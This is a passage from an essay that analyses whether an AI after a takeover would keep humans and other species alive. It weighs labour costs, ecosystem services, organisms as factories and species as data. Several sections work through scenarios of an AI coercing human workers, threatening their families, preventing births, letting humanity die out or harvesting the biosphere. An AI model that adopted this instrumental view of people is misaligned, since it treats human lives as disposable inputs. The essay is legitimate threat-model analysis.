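In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest that Restrepo's paper is a formal version of this kind of argument. Restrepo's formula shows that Grace's comparison depends on the ants' work being hard to replace. Ants are worth $5 a day because people have no cheap machine that can crawl into a crack and clean it. In Restrepo's terms, replacing their work would take a lot of compute. Grace expects that AI will eventually do everything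 humans can, and that people will then be less useful to it than ants could be to us, but she points out that this may not happen at the same time as AI becomes powerful.

Communication can also make things worse for the weaker side. Someone who can understand an offer can also understand a threat, so an AI that wanted people off its land could threaten them instead of paying them to leave. Horses follow commands far better than ants do, so people have trained them to work.

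### What happened to working horses

Horses have worked for people for thousands of years. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, technological progress increased their numbers for much of that time before it caused a collapse. Better harnesses, ploughs and carriages made each horse more useful. Early steam engines also increased demand for horses, because railways moved goods between cities and horses hauled the goods to and from the stations.

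A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* put the number of horses in the United States at around 20 million in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and 6.65 million today, which implies a fall of about 78% by 1959. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives a steeper decline, to 70% below the peak by 1950 and 85% below it by 1960. The counts may differ in whether they include mules and horses kept outside farms, but the decline is very large in both.

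Horses kept their comparative advantage, since they were still better at pulling carts than at anything else, but cars and tractors were cheaper. Smith points out that the main costs of a horse were stable space in cities and the human time spent caring for it, since feed was getting cheaper. One writer noted in a commentary for the World Economic Forum (2015) that economists' usual reassurance about new technology applies just as well to horses. New technology makes goods cheaper, customers spend their savings on other things, and new industries hire the workers who lost their jobs. This should have kept up demand for horses as well as it kept up people's wages, but no new industry needed 15 million horses.

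Owners did not need to send all these horses to slaughter for the population to fall by 78%. If horses live about 25 years and breeding stops, about 4% of the original herd dies each year, so a 78% decline would take about 20 years. The actual decline took 47 years, so it could have happened just because owners bred fewer replacements. An AI could reduce the human population in the same way, without killing anyone.

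The number of American horses has since recovered somewhat, mainly because people enjoy riding and racing them. A few still do farm work, notably for the Amish, who avoid much modern machinery on religious grounds. Neither reason has much to do with whether a horse's labour is cheaper than an engine's. If people survived for similar reasons, it would be because an AI liked having them around.

Tabarrok thinks people would fare better against AI than horses did against engines. He argues that engines beat horses by about the same margin at every job, while AI's abilities are uneven. Unlike horses, people can also use new tools, such as tractors, and they own the machines. Several readers replied that horses had special abilities too, such as finding their own food, healing from injuries and following a road without a driver, but that these did not save most of their jobs.

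The ownership argument fails after a takeover, since people would own no more than a horse does. People's ability to use tools would still matter. A person with a good inspection device might check 40 pumps a day instead of 10, which would lower *m* from 10 to 2.5 and make them worth their keep in the earlier example. But a tool that does most of the inspection may need only a small improvement to do all of it.

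### How many people, and in what condition

Until robots become cheap, the value of their labour could protect billions of people. If a robot costs $7,500 for a year of human work and a worker with one dependant costs $2,200, an AI gains over $5,000 a year from each adult to whom it can give useful work, before the cost of supervising them and guarding against revolt. Guards that used 1,000 watts per person, as in the earlier estimate, would need about 8,800 kilowatt-hours a year for each person. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $440, much less than the gain.

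Once robots are cheaper than people, only people with skills that are very hard to replace would be worth feeding. If one person in ten thousand had such skills, the AI would keep 800,000 people. That is far more than the few thousand that Vermeer's team thought could repopulate the world, but the AI would have no use for the labour of the other 99.99% of humanity. If nobody had such skills, it would have no reason to keep anyone alive for their labour.

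An AI that could force people to work would not always gain by doing so. Forced workers tend to hide what they know and work carelessly, so employers have often had to reward people whose jobs need skill or judgement. An AI that watched every movement could detect carelessness much more easily. It might still feed its surgeons well, as a farmer takes good care of a valuable ox, but give people who carried loads only enough to keep them working.

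Wild species would gain little if the AI kept human workers. The fields that fed the workers would displace forests, although a smaller workforce would need fewer fields. Livestock would survive only where the AI lacked a more efficient source of food or pulling power.

People who could not work would be in the greatest danger. An AI might support children and elderly relatives because parents worked better when their families were safe, or because it could control workers by threatening their families. Without such a reason, it would save $1,100 a year for each dependant it stopped feeding. A baby would not start to repay its keep for about fifteen years. If the AI expected robots to be cheaper than people by then, it would have no economic reason to let anyone have children, and humans could die out even if it kept every worker alive to the end of a long career.

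## Whether machines would need working ecosystems

An AI that kept human workers would have to provide them with food, water and breathable air. Farms, rivers and forests supply most of these today, and ecologists use the term "ecosystem services" for such benefits from living systems. If machines needed these services too, an AI would have a reason to protect many species even after it stopped needing people.

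### What living systems supply

Pollination is useful to an AI only if it has people to feed. Without animals to carry pollen, apple and almond trees would produce little, but wheat, rice and maize would yield as much as before. Wind pollinates maize, and wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves. These three crops supply over 40% of the world's calories. Pear growers in parts of Sichuan already pollinate their trees by hand with brushes, and robots could do the same.

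Machines don't eat, and their human workers may not always need farmland. Some bacteria grow on hydrogen, carbon dioxide and a few minerals, and companies have begun to sell protein made this way. If a fifth of the electricity used in the process became food energy, feeding a person, whose body uses 100 watts, would take 500 watts. That would require 12.5 square metres of solar panels instead of 2,000 square metres of cropland. Over a year it comes to about 4,400 kilowatt-hours, close to what the robot in the earlier example would use to do a person's work. Nobody has yet spent years on such a diet, so it might not be healthy. If it were, the AI could feed people using far less land, but it would no longer need wheat, bees or cattle to do so.

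Machines would need soil mainly as stable ground. Roots hold slopes together and keep dust out of the air, where it can settle on solar panels and block light. A panel in a desert can lose around half a percent of its output a day until it is cleaned. Losing the roots would affect machines directly, but gravel also holds down dust, and robots already brush panels clean in some deserts.

Machines use water for cooling and for washing silicon wafers. Rain would still fall on a lifeless planet, because the Sun would keep evaporating seawater. Forests and wetlands make rivers steadier and cleaner, but a chip factory has to purify its water anyway, because it needs water far purer than any river's. The factory could start with seawater. Desalination takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so a factory that used 20 million litres a day would need an extra 3 megawatts, and large factories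 already draw over 100 megawatts.

Solar panels and nuclear reactors work without oxygen. Without it, metal would last longer because it would rust less, and there would be less risk of fire. Coal-fired power stations and people do need oxygen, but it would not run out soon even if every plant died. The air holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes. Burning all the coal in Freitas's inventory would use 2 to 5% of that, and reactions with rock would take millions of years to use the rest.

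An AI that relied on people might look after the parts of nature those people need. Legal Planet's *Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep?* suggests that AIs might limit air and water pollution to keep their human workers healthy. This reason would disappear once robots took over the work. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a group of AIs builds enough robots to run an economy without people, then harvests the biosphere, humans included, for building materials and fuel.

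### Biosphere 2

Replacing all these services at once is much harder than replacing one, as eight people found in Arizona. In September 1991 they moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building of 1.3 hectares with a farm, a small rainforest, a savanna, a marsh and an ocean with a coral reef. They planned to live for two years on what the living things inside produced.

Within 16 months, oxygen in Biosphere 2 had fallen from 21% of the air to about 14%, which made breathing as hard as it is above 4,000 metres, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using oxygen faster than the plants produced it. The microbes gave off carbon dioxide, which the plants could have used to make more oxygen, but the building's bare concrete absorbed much of it. Of 25 vertebrate species, 19 died out, as did all the pollinating insects, while ants and cockroaches thrived.

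The experiment is good evidence that people did not know how to build a working ecosystem, and an AI might struggle too. But that wouldn't be a problem for an AI that gets nothing from ecosystems such as rainforests. It also wouldn't need an ecosystem to supply human workers with air. The crew of a nuclear submarine can stay under water for months, breathing oxygen that a machine makes from water, although their food still comes from farms.

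Biosphere 2 is a more useful warning for an AI that expects to need people for decades. If the AI ruined the world's farmland, it might be unable to restore it, and it might discover a problem like the one with Biosphere 2's concrete only after the damage was done. The AI would be sensible to test a substitute for years before letting the farmland die.

### Would machines need life to keep the Earth cool?

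Of the services that ecosystems provide, a stable climate is the one machines are most likely to need for themselves. Storms and floods can wreck power lines and data centres, and hot air makes chips harder to cool. The British scientist James Lovelock expected self-designed machines, which he called cyborgs, to become far more intelligent than people. But in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from his book *Novacene* (2019), he wrote that they would need humans and the rest of the organic world to keep the planet cool. Lovelock is best known for the Gaia theory, which holds that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life.

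The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and Lovelock thought life had kept the Earth from overheating. Sea creatures use carbon dioxide to build their shells, which pile up as chalk and limestone when they die, keeping the gas out of the air. Plants cool themselves by evaporating water. In an interview with the NZ Herald, Lovelock compared a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which stays cooler. Living things can also change how much sunlight the Earth reflects. In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson illustrated this with Daisyworld, a computer model described in Noema's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*. Only black and white daisies live there. As the planet warms, white daisies spread and reflect more light, which lowers the temperature. When it gets too cold, black daisies spread and absorb more light.

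Lovelock, in *Gaia’s Fever*, another extract from the book, gives the temperatures he feared:

- Above about 15 °C at the sea surface, nutrients no longer rise from the colder water below. Plankton starve, and life on land loses a source of sulphur, selenium and iodine.
- At around 40 °C at the sea surface, evaporation adds so much water vapour, a greenhouse gas, that the warming feeds itself.
- At a global average of 47 °C, the Earth starts to turn irreversibly into a planet like Venus, where even silicon-based intelligence could not survive.

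Earth's surface now averages about 15 °C, and Lovelock thought it very unlikely that all of it would get anywhere near 47 °C in the imaginable future. He worried more that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could disable the living system that removes carbon dioxide.

Computer chips often run at 70 °C or more, so machines would still work at 47 °C. The danger to an AI would be the runaway warming that Lovelock expected to follow. The limit for plants may also be higher than he thought. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes a paper that puts it at 338 kelvin (65 °C), because one grass can survive that temperature in hot ground with the help of a fungus. Some plants might therefore keep removing carbon dioxide almost until runaway warming began, though one unusual grass could not remove as much as all the world's forests do.

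An AI that let all the plants die would lose their cooling effect only gradually. Volcanoes release roughly 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon a year and the air holds about 900 billion, so even if nothing removed carbon dioxide, volcanoes would take some 9,000 years to double the amount in the air. Carbon released from dead plants would warm the planet faster. Living things and soils together hold at least 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon. If all of it reached the air, carbon dioxide would roughly triple. At 3 °C of warming for each doubling, the planet would warm by about 5 °C, or less if the sea absorbed some of the carbon.

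To cancel 5 °C of warming, an AI would have to cut the sunlight that the Earth absorbs by about 2.6%. Lovelock thought the machines might do this by covering large areas of the Earth with mirrors (Powell, 2019, *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*). The mirrors would need to cover roughly a fifth of the world's land, which an AI might prefer to use for solar panels. The AI could instead spread sulphur droplets in the upper air, as Mount Pinatubo did when it erupted in 1991 and cooled the Earth by about half a degree. This would leave the land free, but the AI would have to keep replacing the droplets.

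Once an AI could build a sunshade in space, keeping forests for their cooling would be a poor use of land. The shade would need an area of about 4 million square kilometres, somewhat larger than India. At 5 grams per square metre, it would weigh 20 million tonnes, about 1% of the weight of steel the world makes in a year. Forests cover ten times the shade's area, and solar panels on that forested land could supply 80 times the power humanity uses now.

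Lovelock told the NZ Herald that silicon-chip life alone could not maintain Gaia. That may well be true, but machines would need only a suitable temperature, and white paint reflects sunlight as well as white daisies do. Forests would do little to help if the heat came from the AI's own industry. Waste heat alone would raise the average temperature to 47 °C between the eleventh and twelfth doublings of power use.

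An AI could also stop needing a cool Earth. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people need machines to survive. If an AI moved its industry off the planet, it would no longer have a reason to keep the Earth cool, but it would also have removed the main source of heat.

Lovelock's argument is also a better reason to keep trees than to keep people. Forests and plankton cooled the Earth long before humans existed, and humans are now warming it. An AI that valued forests for their cooling might want fewer people, because people cut forests down. Lovelock expected all organic life, including the forests, to die out eventually. He wrote that machines would need it "initially at least", and Powell reports that Lovelock thought they might later remake the planet for themselves,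 with trees that bore batteries instead of fruit.

### The parable of the bees

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez is more hopeful. He imagines the cleverest bees of 10,000 BC warning one another that humans are becoming powerful enough to wipe them out. The danger is real, but the bees exaggerate it because they overlook pollination. Humans could probably exterminate bees today but protect them out of self-interest. An AI might find people just as useful. He also cites gelada monkeys in Ethiopia, which let wolves wander among their young. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the herd.

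People protect bees because they want to eat the crops that bees pollinate and have no cheaper way to pollinate them. They also need large numbers of living bees to do the work, and they discovered this before killing them all. The parable would apply to an AI only if the same things were true of the AI and whatever humans did for it. Bees would be useful to an AI only if it had people to feed.

Brennan-Marquez argues that greater ability is no reason to expect more killing, because it makes both cooperation and killing easier. But greater ability also makes substitutes for living things cheaper to build. If people could build a pollinating drone for less than it costs to keep a bee, they would have less reason to keep hives, however well they could communicate with the bees. Self-interest also leads people to protect some bees much better than others. Beekeepers look after honeybees, while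 many species of wild bee have declined. Beekeepers also move hives from orchard to orchard, replace the honey with sugar syrup and kill queens that perform badly. Humans might survive on similar terms, with an AI deciding where they lived and which of them had children.

### Could machines ruin the Earth without intending to?

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, argues that self-maintaining machines would eventually make the Earth unfit for life, whatever goals they started with. Remmelt Ellen has written up Landry's reasoning, which they call substrate needs convergence. A substrate is the material a thing is made of, such as silicon and metal in a machine or carbon compounds and water in an animal. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the theory applies to machines that can form their own self-sufficient ecosystem.

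Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, and Will Petillo, in a summary called *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), set out roughly these steps:

1. No system can detect, predict and correct everything that its actions cause.
2. Machines that repair, copy and improve themselves keep changing, so some of their parts will start to behave in ways the AI did not intend.
3. Changes that help a part to last or multiply become more common, whether or not they serve the AI's goals.
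4. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
5. Machines last and multiply best in conditions different from those that living things need.
6. The machines therefore push the environment towards conditions that suit them, until organic life dies out.

For example, suppose an update makes one factory's control program order slightly more machinery than the AI wanted. The factory grows faster than the others, so it copies its program into more new factories. Eventually most factories run this version, although the AI never chose it. Ellen compares such changes to toxoplasma, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite continues its life cycle in the cat. The rat is much more capable than the parasite but can't get rid of it.

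Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this kind of selection would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years, because machines can copy code very quickly and make new hardware in days to months. If he is right, an AI's reasons for sparing life would not protect that life for long. An AI might at first aim to keep a forest for its cooling, but its machines would gradually stop serving that goal.

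Petillo says proving the fourth step is beyond the scope of his post, and Ellen's post contains no formal proof. One reader of Petillo's summary objected that people already run complex systems with very low failure rates by keeping them well within their limits and using backups. A superintelligence should be even better at this. Digital copies are also easy to check. A 256-bit check value, a short number calculated from a whole file, would miss a random change only about once in 10⁷⁷ times.

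Defenders of the argument answered that checking bits for errors works well, but that an AI's code would keep changing as it learned, so a backup might soon be out of date. They also mentioned the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight, after two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. This example shows that small errors can slip through, but not that they must build up until the AI loses control of its machines. An AI with no rivals could change its designs slowly and test each change for years.

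The fifth step is also open to doubt. Ellen points out that chip makers melt silicon at over 1,400 °C and that finished chips run best when very cold. Either temperature would kill a person, but factories already melt silicon in furnaces while people work nearby at room temperature. Ellen calls this kind of local control misleading, because machines would also depend on countless other conditions that the AI could not fully control.

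In the comments on *The Control Problem*, he gives low oxygen as one example. Painting the machines would prevent rust much more easily than removing the oxygen from the air by burning carbon, which would take about 450 trillion tonnes of carbon, more than twenty times all the coal in Freitas's inventory.

One commenter compared the machines to oxygen-using life, which probably displaced most of the life that could not tolerate oxygen. The microbes that first filled the air with oxygen did not plan to, so the comparison supports Ellen's claim that a new kind of life could poison an older one by accident. But the change took hundreds of millions of years, and bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in human intestines. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* makes the more modest claim that many kinds of prolonged change would kill humans, even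 if machines gained nothing from the change, because humans need such specific conditions to survive.

The same commenter asked why the machines would not use the rest of the solar system instead, or hold back, as most Hindus in India refuse to eat cows. Ellen replied that some machines would stay on Earth even if others left, because leaving would take more resources and slow their reproduction. Another commenter suggested that protecting cows has an economic basis, because a family without enough land can still own a cow and let it graze on other people's land. If so, the example is weaker evidence that restraint can last when it brings no benefit.

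The first commenter concluded that Landry and Ellen had described a plausible scenario but not a logical necessity. That seems fair, particularly because an outcome that is certain eventually might take 500 years or 50 million. Petillo also argues more simply, without relying on evolution, that people have a reason to stop their industry from ruining the Earth, because they would die too, while self-sufficient machines would have no such reason.

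### Which species an AI would keep

As long as an AI needed human workers, it would have a reason to keep their crops and livestock, the microbes in farm soil, and perhaps some honeybees. It would lose that reason once robots replaced the workers or food from bacteria replaced the crops.

An AI that needed a stable climate would protect plants and plankton until it could build a substitute or move its industry off the Earth. That might take only a few decades if industry doubled every year or two. An AI that wanted only cooling could replace a rainforest with rows of fast-growing trees, but it might well leave the forest alone because a wild forest needs no tending. Many of the animals in it would then survive too. But the AI would have no reason to save a particular species of monkey if the trees didn't need it.

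An AI that was unsure which species it depended on might protect a wider range of them, at least until it had tested substitutes. It would have a reason to keep people alive only if it needed workers, so it could preserve forests for cooling even after all humans had died.

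## Organisms as materials and factories

An AI that needed neither human workers nor a cool planet could still use living things as manufacturing equipment. Duckweed, yeast and pine trees turn common materials into more useful ones, and they reproduce without a factory. An AI would keep them for this purpose only until a machine could do the job with fewer resources.

### What living things make, and how

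Duckweed is a flowering plant a few millimetres long that floats on ponds. Biologists who grew 39 strains under controlled conditions found doubling times between 1.3 and 4.5 days. At two days per doubling, one square metre of duckweed would grow to the area of all the world's land in about three months, if it never ran out of still water and nutrients. It builds itself from just water, carbon dioxide and small amounts of minerals, at the temperature of the pond, and no machine can do anything similar. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* describes a machine meant to copy itself on the Moon from local materials, but its designers are still working on separate aspects of it.

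Cells also carry out chemical reactions with great precision, using proteins called enzymes. Carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme in red blood cells, can process about a million molecules of carbon dioxide a second. Bacteria in the roots of bean plants turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at soil temperature, while a fertiliser factory needs over 400 °C and at least a hundred times normal air pressure. Some enzymes are much slower. The one plants use to capture carbon dioxide handles only a few molecules a second, so leaves need a lot of it.

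A cell builds its enzymes with ribosomes, molecular machines that join small molecules called amino acids in the order set by a genetic instruction. In fast-growing bacteria, a ribosome adds 15 to 20 amino acids a second. Chemists can build short chains without cells, but a protein several hundred amino acids long is usually much cheaper to make by giving a microbe the genetic instructions and letting it grow.

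Larger organisms supply materials in bulk and repair themselves as they grow. A tree that loses a branch seals the wound and puts out new shoots. Timber no longer heals, but it is strong for its weight. Knot-free spruce, pulled along the grain, has about a quarter of the strength of ordinary structural steel and a seventeenth of its density, so a kilogram of spruce can hold about four times as much as a kilogram of steel. Spruce is much weaker across the grain, and it rots and burns.

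### Growing an industry

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how AI could change the economy, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that robots and their factories might come to double in months, even with technology much like today's. He added that organisms reproduce much faster. If an AI could grow something that multiplied like an organism but could also compute, or take instructions from outside computers, he said it could produce bodies and computing power "at ludicrous speeds".

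One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note on industrial growth suggested that the AI might first grow "biorobots", which would build giant but otherwise ordinary factories and mines. These would then produce chips, power equipment and metal robots. Nobody has made such creatures, but the doubling times explain their appeal.

| What copies itself | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
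| Bacteria supplied with food | 20 to 60 minutes | 3 to 10 hours |
| Fast cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight | 12 to 24 hours | 5 to 10 days |
| Duckweed | 1.3 to 4.5 days | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Fruit flies | about 3 days | about a month |
| Robots and their factories | about a year at first | up to 10 years |

The figure for fruit flies assumes that their numbers grow a hundredfold in three weeks. The figure for robots is Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry to estimate about the same doubling time for a fully automated economy. The doubling time should shorten as robots get cheaper.

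But only small organisms multiply this fast. A mare carries a single foal for eleven months, and the foal needs about three more years before it can do heavy work. An AI that wanted workers strong enough to move an electrical transformer would do better to build robots than to breed animals. Microbes and insects could still help to make chemicals and materials and to do delicate work.

Even for microbes, doubling times are misleading because they assume ideal conditions that somebody has to provide. Bacteria can double every 20 minutes in a tank of sugar, but the AI also has to produce the sugar, and the equipment for that takes much longer to double. Shulman says cyanobacteria do not feed the world because it is hard to keep them in ideal conditions and to get the product out of the water. Duckweed stops doubling when it covers the pond, so the AI has to dig more ponds for it to keep growing.

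An AI would also have trouble getting computing power from organisms. A fruit fly grows a working brain in days, but Shulman points out that brains form partly random connections and have no socket for loading data. An AI would therefore have to train each new brain separately, whereas it can copy itself to a new chip as a file. No known organism makes copper wire or the pure silicon crystals that chips require, so an AI could grow many organisms to do physical work and still lack enough chips to control them.

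Engineered organisms also change as they multiply. A microbe engineered to make a drug or a plastic spends energy on it, so a mutant that stops making the product grows faster and eventually outnumbers the original cells in the tank. Manufacturers already deal with this by throwing out the old culture and starting again from frozen cells. An AI could do the same, but it could not expect organisms released into the open to keep working as designed for years.

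Biology's speed would therefore be most useful to an AI early on, when it had few robots and wanted many. Once robots could build factories in weeks, the AI would have much less reason to grow workers.

### Leaves and solar panels

A solar panel that turns 20% of sunlight into electricity delivers about 40 watts per square metre on average. Plants store much less. *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems* gives estimates of 0.25 to 1% for photosynthesis worldwide, or 0.5 to 2 watts per square metre. Crops in favourable conditions reach 2 or 3%, according to *Improving crop yield potential*, but the theoretical limit is only about 5%. *Here comes the sun* explains that plants can use only half of the sunlight that reaches them and lose most of that half to reflection, heat and their own chemistry.

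Land plants store energy at a combined rate of about 38 trillion watts. An AI that harvested all their growth would get less than twice the power humanity uses now.

Solar farms convert a smaller share of sunlight than their panels do, though, because developers leave gaps between the rows so the panels do not shade one another, and dust, heat and wiring cause further losses. Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, used data from more than 600 large solar farms and found that they typically turn 4.1 to 5.6% of the sunlight falling on the whole site into electricity. That is about 10 watts per square metre, still five times as much as a plant that stores 1% of the sunlight.

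The gap narrows further if the AI wants carbon-rich material instead of electricity. Leger and colleagues calculated what happens when a solar farm feeds bacteria:

1. The farm turns about 5% of the sunlight into electricity.
2. Roughly a quarter of the electricity goes to supporting jobs, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air and stirring the tanks.
3. The rest splits water to make hydrogen, which keeps 70% of the energy.
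4. Bacteria living on the hydrogen store 32% of its energy in their bodies.

The dried bacteria hold about 0.8% of the energy in the original sunlight, which is much more food energy than farming provides. A square metre of maize yields 2,640 kilocalories a year, or about 0.2% of the energy in average sunlight, because people eat only the grain. Even after the extra processing that makes the bacteria safe for humans, about 0.4% remains. But if stalks, leaves and roots are useful too, an ordinary field can store about as much energy as the solar farm and its tanks.

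Plants are therefore most competitive where the AI wants the bulk of the plant itself, as with timber or fibre, or where the factory-made substitute is still worse. Rubber trees, for example, supply nearly half of the world's rubber, and aircraft and heavy truck tyres depend on natural rubber.

A plant also builds its own solar collector. Duckweed that doubles in two days takes only that long to collect as much energy as its body contains. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman cited studies in which the best solar panels, in very sunny places, take about two-thirds of a year to return the energy used to make them. He expects this time to fall well below a year, even including the energy used to build new panel factories, and thinks that energy supply could eventually double in a month.

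Whether an AI prefers trees or solar panels therefore depends on what it is short of. A square metre of fast-growing plantation produces roughly 1 kilogram of dry wood a year. The same area of solar farm supplies about 315 million joules a year, enough to make 15 kilograms of steel from ore. Wood is four times as strong as steel for its weight, so that much steel can hold nearly four times as much as the wood. But making steel requires panels, a mine and a steelworks, while the trees need only soil and rain. An AI with plenty of land and few factories might plant trees, and later cut them down to make room for panels.

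### Could designed machines outdo cells?

Cells would lose even their advantage in building precise molecules if an AI could design molecular machines that worked better. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building such machines by mechanosynthesis, which means moving atoms or small groups of atoms directly into place. By his calculations, tiny factories made this way could double every hour. Some bacteria double faster, but Drexler's machines would use much stronger materials and could build things that no cell can.

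*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an article on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that cells are far from the best possible design because of how they evolved. Evolution can keep a change only if it helps straight away, so it rarely finds a machine that is useless until every part is in place. A nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck and back up, about 15 feet, because the route made sense in fish and evolution never rewired it. Evolution similarly built cells from proteins, which are easy for it to modify but poor as a building material, because the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond.

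Engineers have already outdone evolution in some ways. For example, transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons fire. As an example of a molecular machine, the article cites Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or sapphire-like pressure tank a thousandth of a millimetre wide. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. According to the article, this exact design may well not work, but an engineer needs only one design that does.

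The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley disputed mechanosynthesis in an exchange with Drexler published in 2003. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, that the tools would be too bulky to control them all, and that atoms would stick to the tools. He added that enzymes avoid these problems by working in water, but that chemistry in water can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his machines would not need to grip every atom separately, and that ribosomes already bring reactive molecules together in a controlled position.

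The physicist Richard Jones raised what seems a stronger objection in *Soft Machines* (2004). At the scale of molecules, heat constantly shakes every part, water drags like treacle and surfaces stick together, so a tiny copy of a gearbox would bend and jam. Cells use floppy parts that take advantage of the shaking and stickiness, and proteins work partly because their bonds are weak. Jones allowed that cells could be improved on, but he expected the better machines to be soft and wet too, at least if they had to work in ordinary conditions.

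Yudkowsky and Soares's side has the stronger general argument, because evolution is unlikely to have found the best design for everything. But aircraft don't build more aircraft, and more than thirty years after *Nanosystems*, nobody has made a machine out of hard materials that can copy itself from simple ones. *If Anyone Builds It* also grants that some of biology's own molecular machines, such as the rotor that makes a cell's fuel, are extraordinarily efficient. An AI might easily make something that stores oxygen better than a cell does, but find it very hard to make something that reproduces better.

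The same disagreement affects estimates of how fast an industry might grow. Davidson and Hadshar treated animals' doubling times as roughly the fastest robots could reach, but a commenter on their note thought this underrated what a superintelligence could do.

If Drexler is right, an AI would need cells mainly to get started. Ribosomes would make proteins, the proteins would make tougher tools, and those tools would build the first hard machines. Soon afterwards, the AI could have no more need for cells as factories. If Jones is right, an AI might use something like living cells for as long as it needed complicated molecules, though it could still redesign them until they no longer belonged to any natural species.

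### From the slaughterhouse to the tank

Insulin shows how little of nature an AI would have to keep for this purpose. For decades after doctors first treated a diabetic patient with it in 1922, manufacturers extracted it from the pancreases of cattle and pigs. Two tons of pig pancreases yielded about 230 grams, enough to treat roughly 450 people for a year at a typical dose. As the number of patients grew, manufacturers worried they would run out of pancreases.

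In 1978, scientists at the company Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre made human insulin without using an animal. They used the known order of its 51 amino acids, which form two chains, to work out DNA instructions for each chain. They built the DNA chemically and inserted it into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The bacteria produced the chains, which the scientists purified and joined. American regulators approved the product in 1982, and nearly all insulin now comes from bacteria or yeast rather than from animals such as pigs. A manufacturer thaws a small vial of cells, grows them in larger and larger vessels, and extracts the insulin from the final tank.

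An AI that had killed everyone would not need insulin, but it might want enzymes for its own chemistry, and engineered microbes can make those too. Laboratories copy DNA with a heat-resistant enzyme that came from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring. Manufacturers now make it in *E. coli*, so the supply would continue if the spring dried up. They need the spring only as a place to look for new enzymes. That would give an AI a reason to keep information about species, but perhaps not the species themselves.

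If an AI used 1,000 species as factories and sources of material, it would keep about one in 2,000 of the species biologists have named. Most would be microbes, with perhaps some duckweed and a few kinds of tree. Tigers, whales and almost all insects would get no protection from this. The tanks used to grow microbes would not shelter wild species either, because manufacturers sterilise everything that goes into them to keep stray microbes out.

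An AI could increase the amount of living matter while wiping out most species. Shulman points out that much of the ocean supports little life because nutrients sink out of the sunlight. People could help life spread there by keeping nutrients near the surface on floating platforms, and could water the Sahara with desalinated seawater. An AI trying to grow as much plant material as possible might do both and fill the new habitat with a single engineered alga.

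Human biology could be useful to an AI without giving it a reason to keep humans alive. Drug companies make many of their antibody treatments in cells descended from ones a scientist took from a hamster's ovary in 1957. Laboratories around the world still grow cells from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, an American woman who died of cancer in 1951. An AI that wanted human cells could likewise keep them dividing in tanks long after the last person had died.

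## Species as a store of information

Thomas Brock, an American microbiologist, found the bacterium with the heat-resistant enzyme in a Yellowstone hot spring in the 1960s. He wanted to know how anything could live in water that hot. About twenty years passed before anyone used the enzyme to copy DNA. Anyone who had destroyed the spring before Brock's discovery would have lost a tool that nobody yet knew would be useful. An AI that no longer needed living things for work, cooling or manufacturing might still keep them for what it could learn from them.

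### Does data gain value as its owner gets smarter?

The legal scholar Dan Farber made this argument in 2018, in a Legal Planet post on endangered sheep. He starts from the economic principle that a thing becomes more valuable as its owner finds better uses for it. Oil became much more valuable once people could use it to run engines as well as to make kerosene for lamps. Similarly, a more intelligent owner can do more with the same data. An ecosystem holds data in its DNA, in the way DNA builds cells and bodies, and in the interactions between species. Farber suggests that an AI might find useful chemical reactions there, or learn things about complex systems that help it improve its own design. Even an AI with no present use for it would be clever enough to see that the data might be useful later. He thinks this holds whatever the AI's goals are.

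The program AlphaFold is a good test of the idea. It learned to predict the shapes of proteins from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment, together with a huge number of protein sequences from living things. By 2022 it had predicted over 200 million shapes. Better software made the existing sequences much more useful, as Farber would expect, but it also means that biologists can often learn a protein's shape without doing an experiment. A smarter owner of the data gets more out of each piece, and so may need fewer pieces.

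The comparison with oil is also less reassuring than it seems, because people pumped oil out of the ground once it became valuable. Copying data doesn't use it up, but an owner with a good copy may stop needing the original. If Farber's argument is right, an AI has a strong reason to study a coral reef, but it has a reason to keep the reef alive only until it has learned most of what it can from it.

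### Complexity as a scarce resource

A 2023 essay, *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, applies a similar argument to humanity. It has five steps:

1. Learning is a kind of compression. A neural network trained on text stores the patterns in the text, which take up much less room than the text itself.
2. An agent with a better compressed model of the world has more accurate beliefs and pursues any goal more effectively. Almost any AI therefore has a reason to improve its model.
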